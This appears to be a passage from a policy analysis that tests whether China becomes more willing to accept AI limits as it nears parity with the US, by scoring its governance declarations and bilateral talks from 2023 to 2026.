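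Other Chinese experts are more cautious about where China stands now. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, considers Chinese models broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in difficult reasoning, using software tools and original innovation. He also says that Chinese AI chips often need different software, which slows developers down. Tang Jie, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, thinks China still has to catch up in high-end chips and fundamental AI design.

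None of them speaks for the leadership, and China Daily is a state newspaper with reason to publish good news. Companies also have commercial reasons to exaggerate. Z.ai, for example, went public in January 2026 and was worth about $65 billion by July. Moonshot's expectation of longer gaps between releases is more credible because it reached the press through unnamed sources and makes the company look weaker.

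Beijing has held back purchases of H200 chips even though Chinese companies are short of computing power. It would have little reason to do this if it had given up on making competitive chips. Beijing may also fear that Washington could cut off supplies later, but the policy suggests that it expects domestic chips to be worth waiting for. McGuire likewise thinks that China believes it can close the gap in AI.

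### What a changing gap makes it possible to test

Comparing China with itself over time removes many of the differences in government, economy and rivals that complicate a comparison with the Soviet Union. Xi has led the country throughout, and the Communist Party's distrust of foreign inspectors has probably not changed much. But China's lag in AI fell from 14 months in May 2024 to four or fewer in January 2025, grew to seven or eight by the end of that year, and shrank again in mid-2026.

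If the parity hypothesis is right, Beijing should have been more willing to accept a freeze when the gap was small than when it was larger. McGuire's account predicts the opposite, because China has less reason to accept a freeze when it is close to catching up.

In the earlier worked example, refusal depended on the hope of catching up. China was gaining quickly in January 2025, but by late November 2026 some of its leading companies expected to slow down. If hope is what makes China refuse a freeze, it should be more open to one now than in January 2025, even though it is probably no closer to the frontier.

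Other things changed besides the gap. Trump replaced Biden in January 2025, and by 2026 Mythos had given Beijing a new reason to worry about AI, so greater interest in limits that year might reflect fear rather than near-parity. The gap also sometimes moved within weeks, while governments take longer to change policy.

Anyone running this test has to decide in advance what counts as parity. If parity means being two or three months behind in models, China reached it in early 2025, on Zhang's estimate, and should have been open to a freeze for nearly two years. If it means equality in chips, China is unlikely to get there before 2030, and changes in the model gap can't show how China would behave at parity.

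## The Global AI Governance Initiative, Bletchley and later declarations

China wrote or signed at least six international texts on civilian AI between October 2023 and July 2026. None of them limits China's ability to catch up, which supports the third premise of the parity hypothesis. They give much weaker support to the claim that this is because China is behind, since the United States joined some of the same texts and gave up just as little.

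### The October 2023 Initiative

According to Henshall's *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (2023), the US Commerce Department announced tighter restrictions on selling advanced chips to China the day before Xi announced the Initiative. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) records that China then sent the Initiative to the Secretary-General.

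The text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs contains eleven proposals. The table starts with those that place demands on Chinese as well as foreign developers and ends with those that call mainly for changes outside China. As set out earlier, a commitment is scored "no effect" if China can keep it without changing how it catches up.

| Proposal | Who would have to change most | Score for China |
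|---|---|---|
| Test AI according to its risk, keep it under human control and make it traceable | AI developers everywhere | No effect as written |
| Pass laws on privacy and data security | All governments and developers | No effect |
| Avoid discrimination in data and algorithms | AI developers everywhere | No effect |
| Set up ethics reviews and define who is responsible for what | All governments and developers | No effect |
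| Keep AI from terrorists and criminals, and be careful with military uses | All governments, especially major powers | No effect |
| Use AI for human wellbeing and problems such as climate change | Nobody in particular | No effect |
| Use AI to prevent AI risks | Nobody in particular | No effect |
| Obey the laws of countries that buy AI, and don't use AI to interfere in their politics | Exporters of AI and governments that run influence campaigns | No effect |
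| Give all countries equal rights to develop AI, share it as open source, and end exclusive groups and technological barriers | The United States and its allies | No effect, and faster catch-up if others complied |
| Make decisions gradually and by consensus | Governments that want quick or strict rules | No effect |
| Give developing countries a greater say, and discuss a UN institution to govern AI | Rich countries | No effect |

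The proposal on testing comes closest to a limit, but China named no level of risk at which a developer would have to stop, set no deadline and assigned nobody to check. If testing became compulsory before release, the score could rise to "some effect".

China does regulate its own developers. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes rules from 2023 that require any model offered to the public to reflect "core socialist values" and appear in a public registry before launch. A technical standard also requires developers to sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of them contain "illegal and negative" information. These rules probably slow Chinese companies a little. But Beijing imposed them for its own political reasons, so they don't count as something it gave up for the Initiative.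 They do show that Beijing will burden its developers, even while they are behind, if it cares enough about the purpose.

The proposal on equal rights would help China most. In it, Beijing opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", a phrase that fairly describes how it sees American export controls. If Washington had complied, Chinese companies could have bought as many advanced chips as they could afford.

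The same proposal calls for open-source release, which suits a country whose developers learn from other people's models. That position could become awkward for Beijing once Chinese models are worth withholding. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) cites July 2026 reports by Reuters and the Financial Times that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. The heads of Chinese AI companies said that nobody in government had pressed them to stop publishing their models. Such controls would create the kind of barrier that Beijing asked others to remove.

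Two details of the wording also favour a trailing state. Beijing condemns the theft of personal information but does not mention the theft of model weights or the copying of a rival's outputs, so a Chinese company could distil an American model without going against the Initiative. And if countries decide by consensus, any one of them can block a rule, so China could support a UN institution for AI with little risk that the institution would impose a limit China opposed.

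### The Bletchley Declaration

Two weeks later, China attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including China and the United States, along with the European Union. They resolved to work together to identify and understand the risks of frontier AI, to act on them "as appropriate", and to support an international network of safety research. Each country would develop its own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. The declaration did not require anyone to stop, delay or report anything, so it scores "no effect" for China and every other signatory.

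At Bletchley, China endorsed a stronger description of the danger than its own. The Initiative mentions "unpredictable risks", whereas the Bletchley signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether intentional or accidental, and named problems of control as a source of risk.

The Bletchley Declaration gave companies that develop frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. It defined frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced existing models. In November 2023 that meant GPT-4, and China had nothing close to it, so this responsibility fell almost entirely on American companies.

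That changed within a year. By November 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had overtaken the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. If Beijing had taken the declaration as a commitment, it should have started asking its leading developers to test for catastrophic risks around then. But Graylin and colleagues report that after visiting Shanghai in July 2026, Graylin found Chinese regulators still concerned mainly with information security and political content, and much less with catastrophic misuse or AI escaping human control.

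China's delegate at Bletchley, Vice Minister of Science and Technology Wu Zhaohui, largely repeated the Initiative. According to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023), Wu said China was willing to talk to all sides about regulation and help write a global framework. The South China Morning Post quotes Wu's call to share AI knowledge and release the technology on open-source terms. Wu also said all nations had the right to develop and use AI. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security told Henshall that this alluded to American chip restrictions. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* adds that the delegation promoted the Initiative directly and asked for developing countries to have more say.

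On 2 November, the summit's second day, a smaller group agreed on more practical steps. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, and ten AI companies, none of them Chinese. The governments accepted a growing role in making sure that outside experts tested frontier models from their own countries before and after release. They also planned to share results, where it was safe, with countries where the models would be used.

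China was not a party to this statement, but it is unclear whether it refused to join. The Japan Times (2023) reported the Chinese science ministry's claim that Wu had attended that day's ministerial meeting, although Britain did not list China among the participants. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not* reports that the ministry declined to explain why China had not agreed to the proposal on testing. That sounds as if China refused to join, but Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said beforehand that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and might not be appropriate for China. The opinion article in the South China Morning Post also says that the organisers did not invite Chinese officials to one of the meetings.

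India, Brazil and most of the declaration's other signatories were not parties to the statement either, so China's absence was not unusual. Even a clear refusal would reveal little about China's willingness to accept limits, because the statement would have had Chinese officials oversee tests of Chinese models, with no pass mark and no duty to block a model that did badly. Beijing might still have disliked sharing the results, but that would be an objection to disclosure rather than to limits on its efforts to catch up.

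### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The next summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, a week after the Geneva talks, when China was about 14 months behind. On the first day, the group from Bletchley's second day met again without China. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) describes the result as a follow-up to the testing statement.

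On the second day of the Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out when a model's risks become severe. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* describes the planned thresholds as points at which those risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. One example was a model able to evade human oversight, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). MLex also reports that China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement.

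The excuse of "like-minded countries" is less convincing for the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which lists ministers from India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Of the 28 countries in the Bletchley Declaration, only Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the list, and Ireland belongs to the European Union, which took part.

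China's absence from the Seoul statement is weak evidence for the parity hypothesis, although a state that was far behind did stay out of a plan to draw red lines. The ministers had only agreed to discuss where to draw those lines, so signing would not have slowed China down. Any thresholds based on dangerous capabilities would also have affected American companies first, so a government that cared only about catching up had good reason to sign. Beijing may have objected to a process that Western governments had started and led, or to committing itself before it knew where the thresholds would be.

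Despite the Chinese government's position, the sixteen companies that made separate safety commitments in Seoul included signatories from China, according to the UK government. The companies promised to set thresholds, with advice from governments and safety institutes, at which they would consider a model's risks unmanageable. A company that kept that promise might have to hold back a model, but each company would choose its own threshold.

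The two governments reversed positions at the Paris summit in February 2025, where China signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI and the United States declined. According to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), Vice President JD Vance made it clear that the American priority was to win the AI race and that worries about safety got in the way. The statement did not limit anyone's AI development, so signing it would have placed almost no burden on the leading state.

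China used the Paris summit to defend open-source AI. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, argued that open release helps people find and fix safety flaws, and that the secrecy of some large companies was more worrying. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio replied that criminals could misuse open models, but agreed that openness made problems easier to spot. Fu's argument has some technical merit, but it also favours China, the strongest country in open-weight models.

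The New Delhi summit of February 2026 moved further away from limits on AI. Basu describes an American delegation that promoted the "dominance" of American technology, from chips upwards. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the United States wanted the whole world to use it. Whatever China wants, such an export campaign leaves little room for common limits.

### The Action Plan and the World AI Cooperation Organization

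As safety became less prominent at the summits, China was building its own institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai. Its thirteen points cover cooperation on safety, computing infrastructure, data standards and sustainable development. In it, Beijing describes the United Nations as the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Basu. The plan scores "no effect" because Beijing did not commit to slowing or stopping anything. MLex's *China unveils global AI plan to expand development, governance roles* (2026) reports that a further plan followed a year later, with eight initiatives on subjects such as data, computing infrastructure and open-source AI.

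Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions, but in July, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam sent representatives to a further signing on 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By August WAICO had 37 members, none of them a major Western democracy. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) estimates that the members cover nearly half of the world's land and people.

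China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of the then 38 founding members to approve it. The organisation was not yet fully operational. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications (Magliveras, 2026), so as of 10 November it needed two more.

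This is the only treaty among the texts in this section, so China has accepted legal obligations that it did not accept at Bletchley. The obligations are light, and members mainly pay contributions and take part in a council. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include training, matching countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, building open-source software and aligning technical standards. None of these functions involves capping, inspecting or delaying a member's AI development.

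The council tries for consensus, but if that fails it can decide by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members make a quorum. If all 38 members ratified, a meeting of 26 would be enough, and 18 votes could carry a decision against China's wishes. China has therefore given up the veto it would have under the consensus rule in its own Initiative. Magliveras thinks the organisation could issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty.

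The risk to China is small, though. Most members have modest AI industries and hope for Chinese technology and training, and any member can leave with a year's notice. Above all, the United States does not belong, so any cap the council adopted would stop China and leave the leading state free to continue. No Chinese government would want that, before or after parity, so the organisation is unlikely to produce a common cap.

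China's work on AI governance may affect American companies through technical standards. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that if other countries copy Chinese rules on training data, registration and labelling, Chinese products will already comply, while American companies will have to adapt or leave those markets. This has mostly not happened yet, but the prospect is a plausible commercial reason for China to put so much work into governance.

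### The United Nations

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution that linked AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. It passed by consensus, so the United States did not object. China and Zambia also lead a group of 80 countries and UN bodies that holds seminars on AI capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computers and rules they need to use AI. Basu thinks Beijing likes to work through the United Nations partly because it increasingly believes it can control the organization.

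The General Assembly has since set up two permanent bodies for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and a resolution of August 2025 gave them their terms of reference. Beijing supports this UN process. In May 2026 a Chinese vice minister of science and technology spoke at a UN meeting about China's part in shaping UN-led AI frameworks.

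Neither body can impose limits. Magliveras says these initiatives cannot produce binding regulation and nobody is discussing a treaty on AI. The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and drew more than 1,500 submissions. According to Graylin, most non-governmental groups put safety first, while governments prioritized capacity-building. China's emphasis on development is therefore common among governments, many of which are much further behind than China and have no frontier developers to protect.

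Here is how the two governments responded to the main texts. The scores show what each text would have required of China if it had joined and complied.

| Text | China | United States | Score for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | No effect |
| Bletchley statement on testing, 2023 | Not a party | Joined | No effect |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Attended but did not join | Joined | No effect |
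| UN resolution on capacity-building, 2024 | Sponsored it | Allowed it to pass | No effect |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Signed | Declined | No effect |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Proposed and ratified it | Not a member | No effect |

### Costless diplomacy or early steps

Critics of China's diplomacy can point out that when Beijing writes the text, the most consequential demands consistently fall on the United States, while the duties China accepts are ones it can meet without changing course. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* (2026) interprets Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai this way, taking his opposition to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI as an attack on American technology restrictions. It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, who says that China wants access to foreign models, talent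 and chips because it needs them "at this stage". Gao's phrase implies that China might become less enthusiastic about openness once it caught up.

Drexel suggested in 2023 that joining discussions of AI safety could give China time to work on its own AI, whether or not its officials were worried about safety. Engagement also improves Beijing's reputation, even if it has been "more performative than substantive", as Wong and Fedasiuk concede. Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, which is an inexpensive way to win goodwill. This reading of China's motives fits the weak form of the parity hypothesis well.

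One reason to see the declarations as early steps is that Chinese scientists were also calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Several of them, including Andrew Yao, one of the country's best-known computer scientists, made that call with foreign colleagues on 26 October 2023, just before Bletchley. Drexel noted that the Chinese authorities rarely welcome public petitions and guessed that officials might have approved this one. China has since gained a counterpart to the Western safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, call its emergence a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China, but expect it to face substantial challenges at home.

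In Shanghai, Graylin found some support for more concrete rules. Several Chinese contacts, without being asked, supported an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Participants at one session also proposed common tests, mutual recognition of results and a shared vocabulary for AI incidents. None of these proposals would cap anyone's AI, but countries cannot agree to a threshold until they agree on how to measure what a model can do.

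Vague declarations have sometimes preceded treaties. Moscow endorsed the idea of keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit more than three years before it signed the Outer Space Treaty. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Henshall that the Non-Proliferation Treaty proves hostile powers can cooperate on a shared interest. Both treaties required Moscow to give up little, however, so they show that declarations can lead to treaties but not that they lead states to make sacrifices.

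So far, the texts fit better with the reading that China's commitments demand little of it than with the reading that they are early steps towards common rules. If they were early steps, the commitments should have become more demanding between 2023 and 2026. Instead, China added a headquarters, a council and training courses, but no threshold, testing duty or reporting requirement. The early-steps reading has better support among Chinese scientists and in the new safety association than in anything the government has signed. Both readings could be true if officials want access to technology while experts want rules.

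Graylin accepts much of the sceptics' view of Beijing's motives but rejects their conclusion. He argues that Washington should judge an arrangement by whether it improves on the present and gives each side something new to verify, even if Beijing gives up nothing. That is a sensible test for an American negotiator, but it doesn't help to test the parity hypothesis, which depends on whether China will give something up.

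The American record makes it hard to attribute the weakness of these texts to China being behind. The United States signed the Bletchley Declaration while it was ahead, and did not have to cancel or postpone any training runs. It joined the plan for risk thresholds in Seoul, then rejected a milder text in Paris after a change of president. If China preferred empty declarations because it was behind, the United States should have pressed for stronger ones, but it did not do so beyond modest proposals on testing and thresholds.

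China's language has also stayed much the same as it has narrowed the gap with the leader. In July 2026 its embassy in Washington said that Beijing opposed "drawing ideological lines or imposing technological barriers", according to Semafor's *Token diplomacy*. China used almost the same wording in October 2023, when its models were about a year behind instead of a few months. Promises that require no sacrifice are equally easy to make at any distance from the leader, so the declarations cannot show whether China becomes more or less willing to accept limits as it catches up.

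## The direct talks between Washington and Beijing

In direct talks, China can refuse to discuss AI safety until the United States helps it catch up. Several American accounts say that Chinese officials did something like this in Geneva in 2024. Yet in 2026 Beijing agreed to a regular AI dialogue and an incident channel, although Washington had kept chips out of the negotiations. Neither the dialogue nor the channel slows China's catch-up, but China seems to have changed its position on chips.

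### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

The talks grew out of a summit at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. According to the White House, Biden and Xi affirmed there that government experts from both countries should meet to address the risks of advanced AI. *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that American officials told the media before the talks not to expect a concrete agreement. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, describes the participants as mid-level officials.

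The American delegation's leaders were Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought colleagues from the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

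Both governments published short readouts. Geopolitechs (2024) translated the Chinese one, which first appeared on a Foreign Ministry blog.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Candid and constructive | In-depth, professional and constructive |
| Topics | Each side's approach to AI safety and managing risk | AI risks, global governance and each side's other concerns |
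| Complaint | Misuse of AI, including by China | American restrictions and pressure on AI |
| Global rules | Build consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | The United Nations should take the leading role |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed near San Francisco |

Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's, so the omission of export controls from the American account is no evidence that the subject didn't come up. According to the Chinese readout, China took a "stern stance" on the restrictions, and RSIS thinks this clearly refers to the export controls. Beijing also had a new grievance, because the Biden administration was considering whether to extend the controls from chips to the most advanced AI models.

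### Whether China refused to discuss safety

McGuire says the American technical experts outlined the areas of greatest shared risk, while China sent diplomats who complained about chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly says the two sides came expecting different meetings, with the Americans wanting a detailed conversation about the most extreme risks and the Chinese wanting the export controls lifted. *MAD problem*, an article from May 2026, cites people familiar with the talks as saying that the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety at all until the United States lifted its controls on advanced chips.

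According to the American readout, the two sides "exchanged perspectives" on AI safety, which is hard to reconcile with an outright refusal. But diplomats can use that phrase for a meeting where each side reads a prepared statement, and *MAD problem* also makes the milder claim that China has resisted detailed discussions. The Chinese officials probably described their policies in general terms and would not go into detail while the controls were in force.

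The description of the Chinese delegation as diplomats is incomplete. Yang was a diplomat, but three of the bodies in the delegation deal directly with technology, and the internet regulator oversees China's rules for AI models. The White House listed all of them in its readout. But a ministry can send an official who knows little about frontier models, and neither readout names anyone below the delegation leaders. McGuire was a Biden official at the time, so he was well placed to know who spoke.

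Chinese commentary from the time supports the claim that Beijing linked the two subjects. Experts told Global Times that Washington had to abandon "technological protectionism" and work towards common solutions. Li Haidong, a professor at China Foreign Affairs University, described much the same behaviour more favourably, saying Chinese representatives had raised the American restrictions because AI could benefit everyone only if relations were stable.

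Even if the harshest account is right, it does not show that China refused a limit in Geneva, because there is no sign that Washington proposed one. On that account, China demanded help with its catch-up before it would talk, and it did so because it was behind, at least in chips. A country that could make equally good chips would have little reason to care about the controls. But an aggrieved government might refuse to cooperate with a rival that was sanctioning it even if the sanctions did little harm.

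The obvious bargain would have been for Washington to ease its chip controls in return for stronger Chinese commitments on safety. The Carnegie Endowment urges American officials to reject any such deal in 2026, as they did in 2024. Its account does not specify what China would have promised, and without those details nobody can tell whether the promises would have required China to give anything up.

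### Why no second round followed

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says that a second round was due but never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office in January 2025. RSIS had warned soon after the Geneva talks that a Trump administration might suspend them.

This explains 2025 better than it explains 2024. The Biden administration had eight months left after Geneva, and the presidents agreed on human control of nuclear weapons at their last meeting, in Lima. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the mismatch between political officials on one side and technical experts on the other. A disappointing first meeting probably left neither government in a hurry to hold another, and the new administration then didn't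 pursue one.

The long pause therefore does not show that China was avoiding talks while it was behind. McGuire, who is critical of Beijing's motives, says the Chinese government had long sought a dialogue on AI safety. The pause also prevented a useful test of the parity hypothesis, because the two governments were not holding AI talks in January 2025, when the gap between American and Chinese models was close to its narrowest.

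### The Beijing summit of May 2026

The month before Trump went to Beijing, Anthropic refused to give China access to its new model, according to a New York Times report cited in Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting*. Analysts told Semafor that China was unlikely to accept significant guardrails.

The summit produced only an agreement to talk. Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol" on best practices to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Trump said he and Xi had discussed possibly working together on guardrails. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Beijing Says China, US Should Work Together to Promote AI Governance* quoted Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who expected a wider agenda than in 2024, with room for subjects such as youth unemployment.

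Focusing on terrorists and criminals made the subject easier for both governments, because neither had to discuss limits on itself. But Bessent's aim, taken literally, would be awkward for China, because criminals can download Chinese open-weight models as easily as anyone else. Neither government has announced a rule against publishing such models.

According to Fudan University, Bessent also said that the Chinese were "substantially behind us", and that the American lead was why the United States could discuss AI with them and why China was interested in guardrails. This is nearly the opposite of the strong form of the parity hypothesis, in which being behind keeps a state away from serious talks. Bessent had a domestic reason to say this, since talks with a rival look less like a concession if they result from American strength.

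### Chips in the background

Export controls seem to have been at most a minor subject when the two presidents met in Beijing, and it's unclear whether they discussed them at all. Trivium China's *Chip export controls absent from China-US summit* (2026) quotes Greer, the trade representative, as saying that the two sides "did not talk about" them at the meeting. In Fudan University's version of his remarks, he said only that they were "not a major topic". Trump first said the issue had not come up, then said that it had and that "something could happen on that".

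Trivium China, a research firm, concluded that Beijing no longer prioritized getting the controls eased. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) likewise attributes the silence partly to China's push for technological self-sufficiency, which had made relief less urgent.

Washington was offering some relief, but in exchange for money rather than safety commitments. During the summit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in all. Under rules from January 2026, the US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would have to pass through the United States for testing.

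The testing requirement made Beijing worry about tampering and hidden backdoors. The Fudan researchers add that accepting these terms could look like recognising Washington's authority over supply chains. They also say Chinese-made chips already made up more than 41% of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025. When they wrote, Nvidia had not delivered any H200s to Chinese companies.

In May 2026, Beijing could have bought a large number of fairly good American chips without promising anything about AI safety, but it hesitated over the terms. This complicates McGuire's view that it treats AI talks as a way to get technology. Beijing may still want better chips, or the same ones with fewer conditions, but a government that cared only about closing the gap quickly would have been more eager to buy.

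### The September agreement

Planning for a formal dialogue became public in July. According to Asia Times (2026), the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property were likely to top the agenda. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. MacCarthy and Schonander advised the two governments to exchange technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, but not to negotiate an arms-control agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander also wanted to keep export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models out of the talks.

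Beijing had its own fears about such a dialogue. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account tied to Chinese state television, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. The worry is understandable, since Washington also justifies its export controls on national security grounds.

At the Manhattan talks on 20 September, Bessent proposed that each country tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Greer said that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded. According to Stanciuc, the Chinese trade negotiator Li Chenggang called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that they had covered AI, but Beijing did not respond publicly to the proposal. Five days later, Beijing had agreed to an incident channel.

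The agreement appears in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and in a list from China's State Council, the country's cabinet. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both passages, which are almost identical.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agree on its establishment |
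| Its purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of "SI" | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of "AI" |
| The next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incidents | They agreed to establish a channel for "SI incidents" | They agree to establish a channel for "AI incidents" |

The only notable differences between the two passages are the name of the technology and the date of the next exchange. The White House wording would have allowed it in October, while the Chinese wording puts it in November. Neither passage mentions export controls, limits on models or inspections. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear what would count as an incident and how much each government would have to tell the other. A government could therefore comply with the agreement and still decide that an accident was not worth reporting.

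Both texts refer to the "next" exchange because the governments had already held one. China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides held their "first dialogue on AI" that September under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The Geneva talks were a separate track led by diplomats and security officials.

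The move to the trade track gave the talks more senior leaders, but it did not obviously solve the problem that MacCarthy and Schonander saw in Geneva. They want each country to send senior officials with technical experts. The four leading negotiators in Manhattan were a treasury secretary, a vice premier and two trade officials. Their staff continued the talks the next day, and some of them may have known more about AI.

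CBS News reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The governments also agreed to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication as soon as possible, but neither of their texts on AI links the memorandum to the incident channel.

### What happened in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the AI dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings "between our two systems". He did not suggest that either country would have to delay a model that failed a test.

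Six days later, as Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must now identify who uses their chips. American companies also need extra licences to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department saw a higher risk of diversion. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the measure as an interim final rule, which a department can bring into force before considering public comments.

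The timing may not have been meant as a message to Xi. Members of Congress had long been trying to close the rental loophole, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had led a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Whatever the motive, Washington was willing to tighten the controls three days before a summit it expected to advance the AI dialogue.

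Xi still raised AI in Shenzhen, where he called for more communication and coordination against its safety risks, according to Xinhua. Xinhua's account does not mention chips or a meeting of the AI dialogue. AsiaOne reports that Bessent counted an understanding about human involvement in military decisions among the trip's main achievements. Trump spoke against global AI rules.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) makes the larger claim that the presidents agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent describes such an agreement on civilian AI. The phrase may be a loose description of what they said about human control, and it is not enough evidence to credit China with a new commitment.

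There is no good evidence that a separate November round of the AI dialogue took place. Ng reports that the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced the first meeting of the new Board of Trade, which negotiates tariff cuts, held by video on 13 November. The ministry could have announced an AI round just as easily. The two governments may count the summit itself as the November exchange, which would fit Bessent's speech, but the presidents met for only an hour and also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss.

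In November, Xi made a general appeal on civilian AI, and the Americans hoped to share test methods. No common test, definition of an incident or working incident channel appears in the accounts of the summit. There is no sign that Beijing cancelled a fuller round of talks, though the new chip rule might have disrupted plans for one.

### How the results score

On the scale used for the declarations, none of the results scores above "no effect".

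| Result | What China accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | No effect |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Future talks between governments | No effect |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Talks on risks and benefits | No effect |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | A line for warnings, with no published rules for using it | No effect |
| Exchange of testing methods, November 2026 | Nothing definite yet | No effect, even if it goes ahead |
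| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No new published commitment on civilian AI | No effect |

The incident channel currently resembles the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. It could matter more if Washington and Beijing agreed that certain incidents required a developer to withdraw a model. The American chip rule slowed China more than anything in the table.

These results fit the weak form of the parity hypothesis and don't refute the strong form. Bessent and He Lifeng were senior enough to negotiate for their governments, but there is no record that they discussed a specific limit on AI, so the talks were not serious in the sense used here. Since Washington was not proposing such a limit, the lack of serious talks can't be blamed on China alone.

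### Whether China changed its position on chips

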